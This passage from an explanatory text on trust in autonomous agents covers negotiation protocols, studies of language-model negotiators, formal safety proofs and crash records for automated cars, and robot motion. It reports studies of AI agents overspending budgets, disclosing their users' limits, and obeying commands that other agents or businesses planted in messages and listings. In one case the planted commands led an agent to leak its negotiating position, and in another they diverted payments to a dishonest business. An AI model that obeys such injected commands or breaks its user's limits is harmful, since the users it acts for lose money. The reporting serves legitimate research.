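- Symmetry. The rules don't favour one agent for arbitrary reasons.

Stability is the property most directly related to predictability. If nobody can gain by departing from a strategy, an agent's maker can publish that strategy without giving the other side anything to exploit.

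In one protocol that Rosenschein and Zlotkin studied, both sides make an offer at the same time, and in each later round each side either concedes something or repeats its offer. If both repeat their offers, the talks end without a deal. The accompanying strategy comes from the economist Frederik Zeuthen. Each side calculates the ratio of what it would lose by accepting the other's offer to what it would lose if the talks broke down, and the side with the lower ratio concedes.

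Suppose the buyer offers 65 and the seller asks 90. Accepting the other's price would cost either of them 25. If the talks broke down, the buyer would lose the 35 she would gain at her own price, and the seller would lose the 30 he would gain at his. Dividing the first loss by the second gives 0.71 for her and 0.83 for him, so she concedes because her ratio is lower. If they continue like this in small steps, they meet at 80 and split the 40 equally. Apart from a complication in the last step, neither gains by using another strategy.

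However, the calculation requires each side to know the other's limit. If the buyer convinces the seller that her limit is 90, they will meet at 75 instead. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a single buyer and seller who each know only their own limit and may misstate it. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, no rules can ensure that the two trade whenever both would benefit, unless someone subsidises them or forces them to take part.

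Auctions can do better because the buyers compete. In a second-price auction, buyers submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A buyer whose limit is 100 should bid 100. If the next-highest bid is 85, she pays 85. A lower bid would not reduce that price and might lose her the bicycle, while a bid above 100 could make her pay more than the bicycle is worth to her. Her agent's whole strategy, "bid the limit", can be public. The limit still has to stay secret until bidding closes, because a dishonest seller who knew it could enter a false bid of 99.

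### Checking the rules by machine

Bidders also have to trust that the auction software follows its published rules. In 2015, Marco Caminati and colleagues used the theorem prover Isabelle to check a version of the second-price auction in which people can bid for combinations of items. They proved, among other things, that the design allocates every item and never sets a negative price. They then generated the auction software directly from the verified design, so that no programmer could introduce a mistake by translating it by hand. These properties are modest, and a proof about the software can't rule out that a bidder has ties to the seller. But any bidder can benefit from the proof without learning anything about the other bidders.

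A user may also want to know that her agent will not negotiate forever. Michael Wooldridge and Simon Parsons (2000) studied agents that make offers in logical languages. They asked how to tell from a record of offers whether the agents have reached agreement, and whether a given protocol guarantees that they will. The first question is easy when each offer is a single price, but harder when one agent offers 90 if delivery is on Friday or the lock is included, and the other replies with its own conditions. Wooldridge and Parsons examined how the difficulty of both questions depends on the language used for offers.

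When agents negotiate over price, a simple rule can guarantee that the talks end. If at least one side must move toward the other by at least 1 each round, a gap of 40 closes within 40 rounds. But guaranteeing a deal is not always desirable. If the buyer's limit were 100 and the seller's 120, any deal would break at least one limit. The user is better served by a guarantee that the talks will end within 40 rounds, either in an acceptable deal or with no deal.

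### Agents that read each other's code

Software agents could, in principle, read each other's decision-making in full before they act, which people can't do. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this possibility in 2004 under the name "program equilibrium". In this setup, each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program as input.

His result is easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies can each keep or break a promise. Both get 3 if they keep it and 1 if they break it, but a company that breaks its promise while the other keeps it gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each does better by breaking its promise whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. Now let each submit this program:

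*If the other program's text is identical to mine, keep the promise. Otherwise, break it.*

Both programs find a match, and both companies get 3. If one company submits a different program, the other company's program will break its promise and the first company will get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Full transparency therefore makes cooperation stable, which it would not be if the programs were secret.

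The match has to be exact, so one extra space prevents cooperation. Mihály Bárász and colleagues (2014) showed how to relax this requirement with programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will. Such proofs are feasible for short programs written for the purpose, but nobody can produce them for a large language model. Each side also has to be sure that the code it reads is the code the other will run.

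Letting agents read each other's code also doesn't determine the price. The bicycle's buyer could submit a program that pays 80 to one particular selling program and otherwise refuses to trade, and the seller's best response would be to submit that selling program. But pairs of programs that trade at 62 or at 98 would be just as stable. If the buyer's program contains the user's limit as a plain number, the seller can read that too.

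### Budgets as requests

Today's language-model negotiators have none of these guarantees. Users instruct them in ordinary language, and the models usually comply. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often they fail to. Nine models negotiated over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for up to 30 rounds. Sellers knew the wholesale cost and were told not to go below it. Buyers had a budget and were told to reject any deal above it, to get the lowest possible price and not to reveal the budget unless necessary.

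The researchers tried five budgets for each product, from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the wholesale cost. With the lowest budget no acceptable deal existed, so both agents should have walked away. The table shows how often the models broke their limits across all five:

| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
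| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

No buyer overspent when its budget was at least the retail price, so the rates for people with tight budgets are higher than these averages. o3 was the best negotiator overall but broke its budget several times as often as GPT-4o-mini, which was one of the most reluctant to close a deal. All nine models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. A payment system that refuses anything over the budget would reduce even a 0.4 per cent rate of overspending to zero.

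That check would not prevent the other losses Zhu and colleagues found. When buyers had more money than they needed, several models paid more than the retail price. In the conversations the researchers read, this often happened after the seller asked for the buyer's budget, the buyer gave it, and the seller named a price close to that figure. Even buyers that didn't overpay bargained less hard with a bigger budget, and the average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between budgets. These agents treated their budget as an acceptable price, much like the agent that went up by 5. A user could give her agent a lower limit than her real one, but she might lose some deals she would have wanted.

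### Getting the other side to talk

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in results came from the instructions. Every pair of agents negotiated a tenancy, a job offer and the sale of a chair, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. The first two involved several issues, so the agents could increase the total value by trading a concession on one issue for a concession on another.

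The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached agreement more often, and as a result they earned more points overall in the tenancy and job talks. When they reached a deal, they got less out of it than colder agents, while dominant agents got more. The researchers did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways.

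The agent that captured the most value for itself had instructions to attack its counterparts. It put commands in its messages that led other agents to reveal their negotiating positions, making them transparent to an opponent who should not have seen those positions. If a counterpart then offered anything worse than it had revealed, the agent replied "how am I supposed to do that?", a question recommended by the negotiation trainer Chris Voss. A human seller would not disclose his lowest price just because a buyer's email contained a line formatted as an instruction.

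The attacker ranked in the bottom 4 per cent on the competition's other main measure, counterparts' ratings of their experience of each negotiation. The agent with the best combined results had instructions to work through its goals, price limits and strategy before the talks, and safeguards to stop counterparts from obtaining this analysis. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value captured. Vaccaro and colleagues credit the preparation, but results from one agent aren't enough to separate the effect of preparing from the effect of keeping the preparation secret.

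### Taking the first offer

An agent can also give itself away through habits that its user never chose. Microsoft researchers built a simulated market to study how agents shop when many businesses compete for their custom. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe experiments with up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents, covering Mexican restaurants and building contractors. A customer wanted certain items and amenities, such as outdoor seating, and her agent had to find the cheapest business that provided all of them. Her gain was

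U = V × F − P

where P is the price and V is twice the average price of the items she wanted. F is 1 if the purchase met all her requirements and 0 if it missed any.

When the researchers gave agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total gain for customers. When the agents had to search for themselves, going from three results to 100 reduced that gain by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw.

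Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received. The preference was weakest for GPT-4.1 with contractors, where it chose the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent. Some models chose the first every time. A customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equal offers, but an agent that pays before the second arrives can't know whether the offers are equal, so it was not following its instructions to find the lowest price. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses might respond by competing on speed instead of price or quality.

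The researchers also planted false claims and hidden commands in some businesses' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, hidden commands often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

Keeping a user's instructions secret offers little protection against this kind of exploitation, because a business can buy access to the same model and run thousands of practice negotiations to learn how it tends to negotiate. The business may then be able to predict a customer's agent better than the customer can, since she has seen it make only a few purchases.

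### Representing a person

In 2017, Tim Baarslag and colleagues asked when negotiating agents would be able to represent people, and why so few were in real use. They identified three areas in which the technology had to improve together. Agents have to represent their users accurately, which means learning what users want without asking them too many questions. Agents also need a long-term perspective, because a deal today affects the next one with the same person. Finally, users have to trust agents enough to let them act.

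Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agent negotiation with real belongings. Claude, the company's model, interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained for a week in an office chat channel, without needing anyone to approve a deal. In the only run that was binding, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

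The agents did not always represent their users well. One bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another, asked to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, kept up the accent and bargained a seller down from $75 to $65 for a broken folding bike, but it had told every seller in the market that it could spend up to $100.

Anthropic also ran three versions of the market that didn't count. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11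 preferred their results with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is close to Jacovi and Miller's test for warranted trust, in which researchers change how capable a system is and check whether people's trust changes too. The survey measured satisfaction rather than trust, and the participants were volunteers assessing their own employer's product. But if people can't tell that their agent is getting them worse deals, their satisfaction is weak evidence of how much they should trust it.

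Employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively were no more likely to sell, and didn't pay significantly less. They sold for about $6 more, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set. Instructions made a large difference in the competition, where competitors had days to test and refine them, whereas the employees had mostly given a few remarks in an interview. Telling an agent to "negotiate hard" may therefore change its tone without much changing its prices.

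### Bargaining with a car

A user can also negotiate with her own machine. In *Adaptive Negotiation Model for Human-Machine Interaction on Decision Level*, Rothfuß, Ayllon and colleagues (2020) propose that a driver and her automated car negotiate over which way to turn at a junction. They want the two to be equal partners, with neither automatically in charge, because the car may know about traffic that she can't see.

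Each side scores a direction d by how soon it would reach the destination and how much local delay it involves:

U(d) = w_g × (shortest time to goal / time to goal with d) + w_l × (1 − local delay with d / total local delay of all options)

The weights w_g and w_l add up to 1. In the paper's example, the car cares mostly about arriving soon and the driver mostly about avoiding queues. Suppose the options are as follows, with w_g at 0.9 for the car and 0.2 for the driver:

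| | Time to goal | Local delay | Car's score | Driver's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 min | 4 min | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Straight on | 12.5 min | 1 min | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Right | 20 min | 0 min | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The car opens with "left" and the driver with "right". Each has a target score that falls with time:

target = best score × (1 − ν^(1/ε))

Here ν is the share of the negotiating time that has passed, and ε is the concession rate. Each side proposes the option closest to its target without falling below it, and accepts any proposal it scores at least as highly as its own. With ε at 1 for both, the driver moves to "straight on" after 11 per cent of the time and the car does so after 13 per cent, and they agree. If the car's ε were 0.5, it would not move until 36 per cent of the time had passed.

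The car also tries to work out the driver's weights and concession rate from her proposals. It starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each the same probability, and updates them with Bayes' rule:

P(hypothesis | offer) = P(offer | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(offer)

Suppose the car considers values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for the driver's w_g. A driver with 0.5 would open with "straight on" and one with 0.9 would open with "left". If she opens with "right", only 0.2 remains possible. People send few messages in one negotiation, so the car carries its estimates over to the next. It first adds a small amount to every probability, in case she has changed her mind and a hypothesis it had ruled out is now true. She can also rate how strongly she wants a direction on a three-level scale, which gives the car more information.

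The car then adjusts its strategy to what it has learned. It might give in at once to a driver who never budges, or insist on its route if the time saved is worth the effort. The model assumes that the driver bargains by the same kind of formula as the car. If she doesn't, for example because she is turning right to look at a house she might buy, the car may infer the wrong preferences with high confidence.

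The arrangement puts the driver in the same position as the bicycle's buyer, since the car could learn that she gives in quickly and hold out for its own route. But the car is also supposed to act for her, so she has reason to want it to understand her preferences. Its knowledge of her is an advantage if the car uses it to find a route she likes, and a threat if the car uses it to win the argument. Because she and the car negotiate as equals, she also has no final say, which fails the requirement of controllability unless she can overrule the car some other way.

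Rothfuß and colleagues tested the framework in simulation, which can show that it produces varied bargaining behaviour but not that drivers want to bargain. In *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making*, Rothfuß (2022) later used a driving simulator to compare the framework with designs in which either the driver or the car leads. He measured extra travel time and asked the drivers for their opinions. Their opinions matter because a driver may be happy to arrive later if she chose the road.

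## Automated driving

A driver who lets her car choose the route usually also lets it control its distance from the lorry in front. If it follows too closely, she may notice too late to intervene. Researchers have therefore tried to prove in advance that automated cars will drive safely. Some of these cars have now driven far enough without a human driver for their crash records to count as evidence too.

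### Thirty billion miles

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that nobody can establish a car's safety just by counting miles. All three worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems. They put the rate of fatal accidents with human drivers at about one in a million hours, and think the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Testing for that would take at least a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour. Even then, a car that caused one fatal accident every billion hours would have about a 37 per cent chance of finishing the test without one. Any change to the car's planning software would mean repeating the test.

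Simulated miles may not show how an automated car will behave on the road. A simulator might be accurate for one version of the software and still miss an odd manoeuvre by the next version that confuses human drivers.

Their alternative is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which gives mathematical form to five common-sense rules:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if someone else fails to give it.
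4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

These rules can't keep a car out of every accident. A car surrounded by others in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't escape if one of them swerves into it. RSS aims for a car that never causes an accident and can make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. The rules also assume that the car perceives its surroundings correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors propose that at least two independent systems detect each object, and that engineers test these systems on recorded data.

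### Forty metres or thirteen

Suppose a taxi is following a van and both are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h). The taxi needs enough space to stop if the van suddenly brakes. RSS calculates this from the worst case it allows:

1. The taxi takes 0.5 seconds to respond, and may be accelerating at 2 m/s² in the meantime. It travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s.
2. It then brakes at 4 m/s². Stopping from speed v at a deceleration of b takes v²/2b, so it needs another 21²/8 = 55.1 metres.
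3. The van brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres.
4. The taxi must therefore start at least 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres behind the van.

In general, the safe distance is

d = max{ 0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f }

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b_r is the braking it is sure to manage, and b_f is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

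The proof extends this to a whole journey by going from one safe moment to the next. Whenever the gap becomes too small, the taxi responds within half a second and brakes until the gap is safe again or the taxi has stopped. The formula guarantees that it won't hit the van in the meantime. If every driver followed the rules and every assumption held, there would be no accidents.

But the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the taxi can also brake at 8 m/s², its braking distance falls to 27.6 metres and the safe gap to 12.8. Suppose its engineers assume this, but its tyres manage only 4 m/s² on a wet road. The proof would still be valid, but because its braking premise was false, a taxi 12.8 metres behind the van would hit it at about 15 m/s while the van was still moving at about 4 m/s, a difference of 39 km/h.

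The taxi's engineers also can't know how hard the van can brake. If they allowed for unlimited braking, the taxi would have to treat the van as stationary and stay 65.4 metres back, which is impractical in city traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set reasonable values for the assumed braking.

The proof also assumes, less obviously, that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, an assumption Hasuo (2022) calls crucial in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. If the taxi brakes at 8 m/s² and the van at 4 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the cars would touch unless they started about 1.9 metres apart, because the taxi gains on the van before responding.

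People also make mistakes in proofs. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrects a small error that an engineer at a car-parts company had pointed out on LinkedIn in the original derivation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, to check the proof for cars driving one behind the other. It also derives Python code from the verified model in a way that preserves the proof, and uses monitors to detect where a simulated car departs from the model.

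### Agreeing on what to assume

Another IEEE standard, IEEE 2846, appeared in 2022. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), it lists the minimum assumptions that a safety model must make about how other road users can be expected to move in certain scenarios. Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS* reports that the working group, led by Jack Weast of Mobileye's owner, Intel, planned to start from RSS.

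The taxi's designers, for example, would have to assume a limit on how hard the van might brake, but the standard lets them choose the figure. Two manufacturers could therefore both follow the standard and keep different distances. IEEE (2024) later issued guidance on choosing and checking such values. The standard also deals mainly with other road users, whereas the difference between 40 metres and 13 came from an assumption about the taxi's own brakes.

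Manufacturers have another reason to want agreed assumptions. Hasuo explains that, under RSS, a vehicle that has kept to the rules is not responsible for an accident, which would limit its maker's liability. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* claims that a car using RSS "will never cause an accident". This is partly a matter of definition. If the agreed limit on a van's braking were too low, a taxi could hit a van that braked harder, injure its own passenger and still count as blameless.

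Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is probably most useful as a runtime monitor. Hasuo describes a design in which complex software drives the car while the gap is safe, and a simple controller takes over and brakes when the gap is about to become unsafe. But engineers need a separate rule and proof for each of the many kinds of situation, such as following, merging or crossing.

### Asking the leader before joining

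In a platoon, vehicles drive close together and coordinate by radio with the one at the front. Maryam Kamali and colleagues (2017) verified the software agent that decides when a vehicle joins or leaves. A vehicle that wants to join in the middle asks the leader, which tells another vehicle to open a gap and then agrees to the request. The researchers model checked the agent's own program and showed that the agent never starts a lane change unless it believes the leader has agreed.

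Their tool for checking the agent's beliefs couldn't handle exact times, so they built a simpler model with clocks to check that manoeuvres finish within their time limits. The overall result is sound only if the two models describe the same agent. As with the hospital robot that takes the ramp, the agent's beliefs could be wrong, for instance if somebody faked the leader's message.

*A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio et al., 2017) verifies a simulated taxi with similar tools. It proves that if a crash is unavoidable, the taxi chooses an obstacle that will cause low damage if there is one, and otherwise one that will cause moderate damage. However, damage here means damage to the taxi, so on a real street this rule could favour hitting a pedestrian over hitting a wall. The problem doesn't arise in the simulation, which has only abstract obstacles that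 never move, but a proof of the same property for a real car would show that the car is a danger to pedestrians.

### Somewhere to stop

Christian Pek and colleagues (2020) verify a car's path while the car is driving. Before the car follows a new path, it calculates every position that other road users could reach without breaking traffic rules. These sets grow quickly. Suppose another car is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After one second it will have moved between 6 and 11.5 metres, and after two seconds between 6.25 and 26 metres.

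A car that had to avoid all the predicted positions of other road users for the next ten seconds would rarely be able to set off. Pek and colleagues therefore verify only the next short stretch of the planned path, together with a fallback manoeuvre that takes the car from the end of that stretch to a safe stop. If the car can't find a new stretch with a fallback, it carries out the last fallback it verified. This means it can always stop safely, as long as other road users stay within their predicted positions.

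In tests on dangerous situations recorded in real city traffic, the car followed only safe paths, even when its planner ignored other road users. This is a stronger result than verifying one scenario at a time, because the car does the calculation for whatever street it is on. But it still relies on other people obeying traffic rules and on the car's sensors. A cyclist who runs a red light may be outside the calculated set, and so may one the car hasn't detected.

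### Warning the driver in time

Some automated cars rely on a driver to take over when they can't cope. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, describes a method for building a controller that warns her early enough. Engineers specify in temporal logic what the car must do, and a program tries to construct a controller that satisfies the specification whatever other cars do. If this is impossible, the program works out how other cars could force a failure. It then chooses a set of moves by those cars that should trigger a warning. The resulting controller meets four conditions:

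- It decides whether to warn from what has already happened, without having to predict the future.
- It warns the driver at least T steps before any possible failure.
- It keeps the car safe until the warning and for the next T − 1 steps.
- It involves the driver as little as possible.

To satisfy the last condition, the program gives each possible warning a cost:

cost = penalty × (steps to the nearest possible failure) / (number of moves open to the other cars)

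The engineers choose the penalty. A very early warning has a higher penalty because the driver would be in control for longer, so the program searches for the set of warnings with the lowest penalty that still leaves her T steps.

In Sadigh's example, a car has to follow another without losing sight of it, but a third car can get between them. With T set to one step, the program identified three combinations of opening moves by the other two cars that should trigger a warning.

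The right value of T depends on the driver. Sadigh cites reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, and a car doing 20 m/s covers 50 metres in 2.5 seconds. But a driver who has been reading has to look up and understand the situation before she can react to it. The United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping on motorways normally allow her at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself, during which it would travel 200 metres at the same speed. The guarantee also ends when she takes over, which may be when the danger is greatest if Bainbridge was right that skills fade without practice.

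### Doing what other drivers expect

Following distances and fallbacks limit the damage when road users surprise each other. Chiva Gil, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination*, a paper from the 2025 AAMAS conference on software agents, try to make the surprises rarer. Many automated cars use a model to predict what others will do. Their planner also applies the model to its own car, to estimate what others expect of it, and adds a penalty for departing from that. It minimises

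J = Σ [ J_k + γ^k λ KL(q_k ‖ p_k) ]

where J_k is the ordinary cost of step k, such as lost time. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the car's planned position, q_k, departs from the predicted one, p_k. The weight λ sets how much predictability matters, and γ reduces the penalty for later steps. If both positions are bell curves with a spread of 0.5 metres, being 1 metre from where others expect the car costs 2 units, and being 2 metres away costs 8.

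Without the penalty, two simulated cars merging into one lane got stuck in 73.3 per cent of runs, because each kept hesitating in response to the other. With the penalty, they never got stuck, and the rate at a T-junction fell from 30 per cent to zero. The prediction model seems to have worked as a convention about who should go first.

The researchers also put the planner into recordings of real traffic. These are the shares of 30 runs that ended in a collision:

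| | λ = 0 | λ = 75 | λ = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First crossing | 43.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Second crossing | 86.6% | 0% | 23.3% |
| Intersection | 26.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 53.3% | 0% | 0% |

These figures probably overstate the benefit. The other cars replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react, so they would hit a car that a real driver would have braked for. In each scene, the planner replaced a human driver who had got through safely, and the penalty pushed it towards driving as that person had. The experiment shows that the planner can imitate people more closely, but it didn't test how people would respond to the planner.

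Too much weight on predictability can also be harmful. In another test, a robot's task was to reach goal B, but an observer wrongly thought it was probably heading for goal A. With a high λ, the robot acted as the observer expected and never reached B.

### Stepping out in front of a cautious car

A car that always stops for pedestrians is very predictable, and Adam Millard-Ball argued in 2018 that people would take advantage of this. He compares crossing a road to the game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way. Let g be what a pedestrian gains by not waiting, h the harm if a car hits her, and p the probability that it doesn't stop. She gains on average by crossing if

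p × h < g

Some human drivers are distracted, drunk or aggressive, so the probability p that a driver won't stop is high enough to make most pedestrians wait. A pedestrian who knows that an automated car will almost certainly stop can step out whenever she likes. She can exploit the car's predictability, just as a seller could exploit the buyer's agent that raised its offer by 5 each round.

Millard-Ball thinks this might make city centres more pleasant for pedestrians, but could make automated cars so slow that fewer people want them. His argument is theoretical, and it applies only when the car has time to stop. Cities could also put up fences or enforce crossing rules, and pedestrians may not be sure that a car is automated.

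RSS is meant to produce a driving style that is useful as well as safe, because an overcautious car would block traffic and confuse other drivers. A car can edge forward at a junction when another driver hesitates, but it can't deter people from exploiting its caution by threatening to hit them. It has to stop for someone who has already stepped into the road, and people who know this can take advantage of it.

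### The lorry before the pedestrian

A car can also plan around its driver's trust. In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2021), 100 people watched online videos of an automated car approaching a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming lorry, rated their trust in the car from 1 to 7, and said whether they would take over. The researchers used these answers to model how trust changes and how it affects decisions to take over. Including trust clearly improved the model's fit.

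In the model, the probability that a driver leaves the car in control is

S( b × r_s + (1 − b) × r_f )

where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), b is her belief that the car will cope, and r_s and r_f are the values of success and failure. For a pedestrian these are 3 and −9. A driver who is 90 per cent confident will take over about 14 per cent of the time, and one who is 70 per cent confident about 65 per cent of the time.

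A program then chose the best route for a driver whose trust changes like this, and another for a driver whose trust stays fixed. Twenty-two people tried the routes in a driving simulator, eleven on each. Those on the trust-based route took over less often, generally reported more trust and gave more positive answers afterwards.

However, the two routes contained the same three incidents, in the opposite order. The trust-based route began with the lorry, which was easy to deal with, and ended with the pedestrian. The car was equally capable on both routes, so the difference in trust can't have come from a difference in trustworthiness. The difference did no harm in the experiment, because Sheng and colleagues assumed the car always handled incidents safely. But a manufacturer could use the same method to make people trust a worse car, by showing them what it does well before they see what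 it does badly.

### Fifty-seven million miles

The best evidence from real roads comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In a peer-reviewed 2025 study, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared its cars' crashes over 56.7 million miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. They also had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, though there were too few of these for a precise estimate.

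Waymo employees wrote the study, and comparisons with human drivers are difficult because people don't report every minor crash. But only a very large error could explain differences of this size. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims, which depend on who was at fault. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims and 88 per cent fewer property damage claims than human drivers.

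Deaths are harder to compare because they are so rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. That is nearly five times the distance in Kusano's study but far less than 30 billion miles, mainly because the benchmark is human drivers instead of a machine a thousand times safer.

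Waymo changed its software many times during those miles, so not all the results come from the current version. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors would say the count should have restarted with each change. But a long, good record across many versions is also evidence that the company tests its updates well. A passenger who relies on that record is partly trusting Waymo, which Jacovi and Miller's account of trust in AI doesn't cover.

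### Passing a school bus

A good crash record can hide repeated mistakes that happen not to hurt anyone. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars for a software update because they might drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The school district in Austin had reported at least 19 such cases, some after Waymo had tried to correct the problem. These cases would not appear in any count of injuries, but someone comparing the cars' behaviour with a written rule could have detected the first one. Specifications can therefore be useful for judging a driving record, even if nobody can prove that the car will always follow them.

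Some failures are harder to describe in advance. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after some collisions, and dragged her about 6 metres. Pulling over is often the safe response, but here it made her injuries worse. Outsiders also can't judge a driving record properly if the company that keeps it leaves things out. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging, and Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators.

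Remote staff who can help any single car may also be unable to help many at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and too many requests came in at the same time.

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit the child, who had minor injuries. It claimed that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation, partly into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street outside a school. RSS has a rule for places with limited visibility, but to apply it, engineers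 must decide how suddenly a child might appear. Waymo's comparison with a human driver is a good answer to part of NHTSA's question, but it leaves open whether the car should have approached more slowly.

### Proof, tests and records

Regulators require different kinds of evidence. The United States has no federal pre-sale test for automated cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA collects crash reports and can order recalls. The European Union requires approval in advance. Its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and reporting once the vehicles are in use. The rules include a suggested limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. This is a tenth of the rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumed for human drivers, but a hundred times their target for automated vehicles. Britain's Automated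 Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its standard.

California has also made rules about control. Under a law that took effect in July 2026, emergency services can tell a company to keep its driverless cars out of an area, a power that passengers don't have. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars accordingly.

None of these systems requires proof that the car will never cause a crash. Most of the evidence for trusting Waymo's taxis on streets where they already operate now comes from their driving record. That record covers the sensors, the software, the remote staff and the behaviour of real people, all of which a proof has to assume or leave out. Trust in a new software version or a new company has to depend more on tests, because neither has a record yet and another company can't rely on Waymo's.

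Proof helps most where conditions change in a way engineers can measure. A driving record from Phoenix is poor evidence of how a taxi will drive in snow. But suppose snow halves the braking of both vehicles, to 2 m/s² for the taxi and 4 m/s² for the van. The formula then gives a following distance of 10.25 + 110.25 − 50 = 70.5 metres. The taxi can keep that distance on its first snowy day if it can measure how slippery the road is.

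## Robots that move among people

A robot in a hospital corridor often has to pass within a metre of people. Its engineers have to make sure that it doesn't hit anyone. The people it passes need to know where it is going, and usually they can only find out by watching it move.

### Swinging out to the right

Suppose the medicine robot is crossing a lobby towards two doors that are close together, and a nurse is coming the other way. If she knows which door it is heading for, she probably expects it to go straight there. If she doesn't know, she can learn little from a straight path at first, because the paths to the two doors start out almost the same. If the robot is going to the right-hand door, it could swing out to the right early. This path is longer and less expected, but it lets her work out sooner which way to step.

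*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separated two qualities that roboticists had often treated as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently. Handwriting shows a similar difference. A friend would expect someone's diary to be in their usual scrawl, which is predictable but less legible than the careful letters they use on a form.

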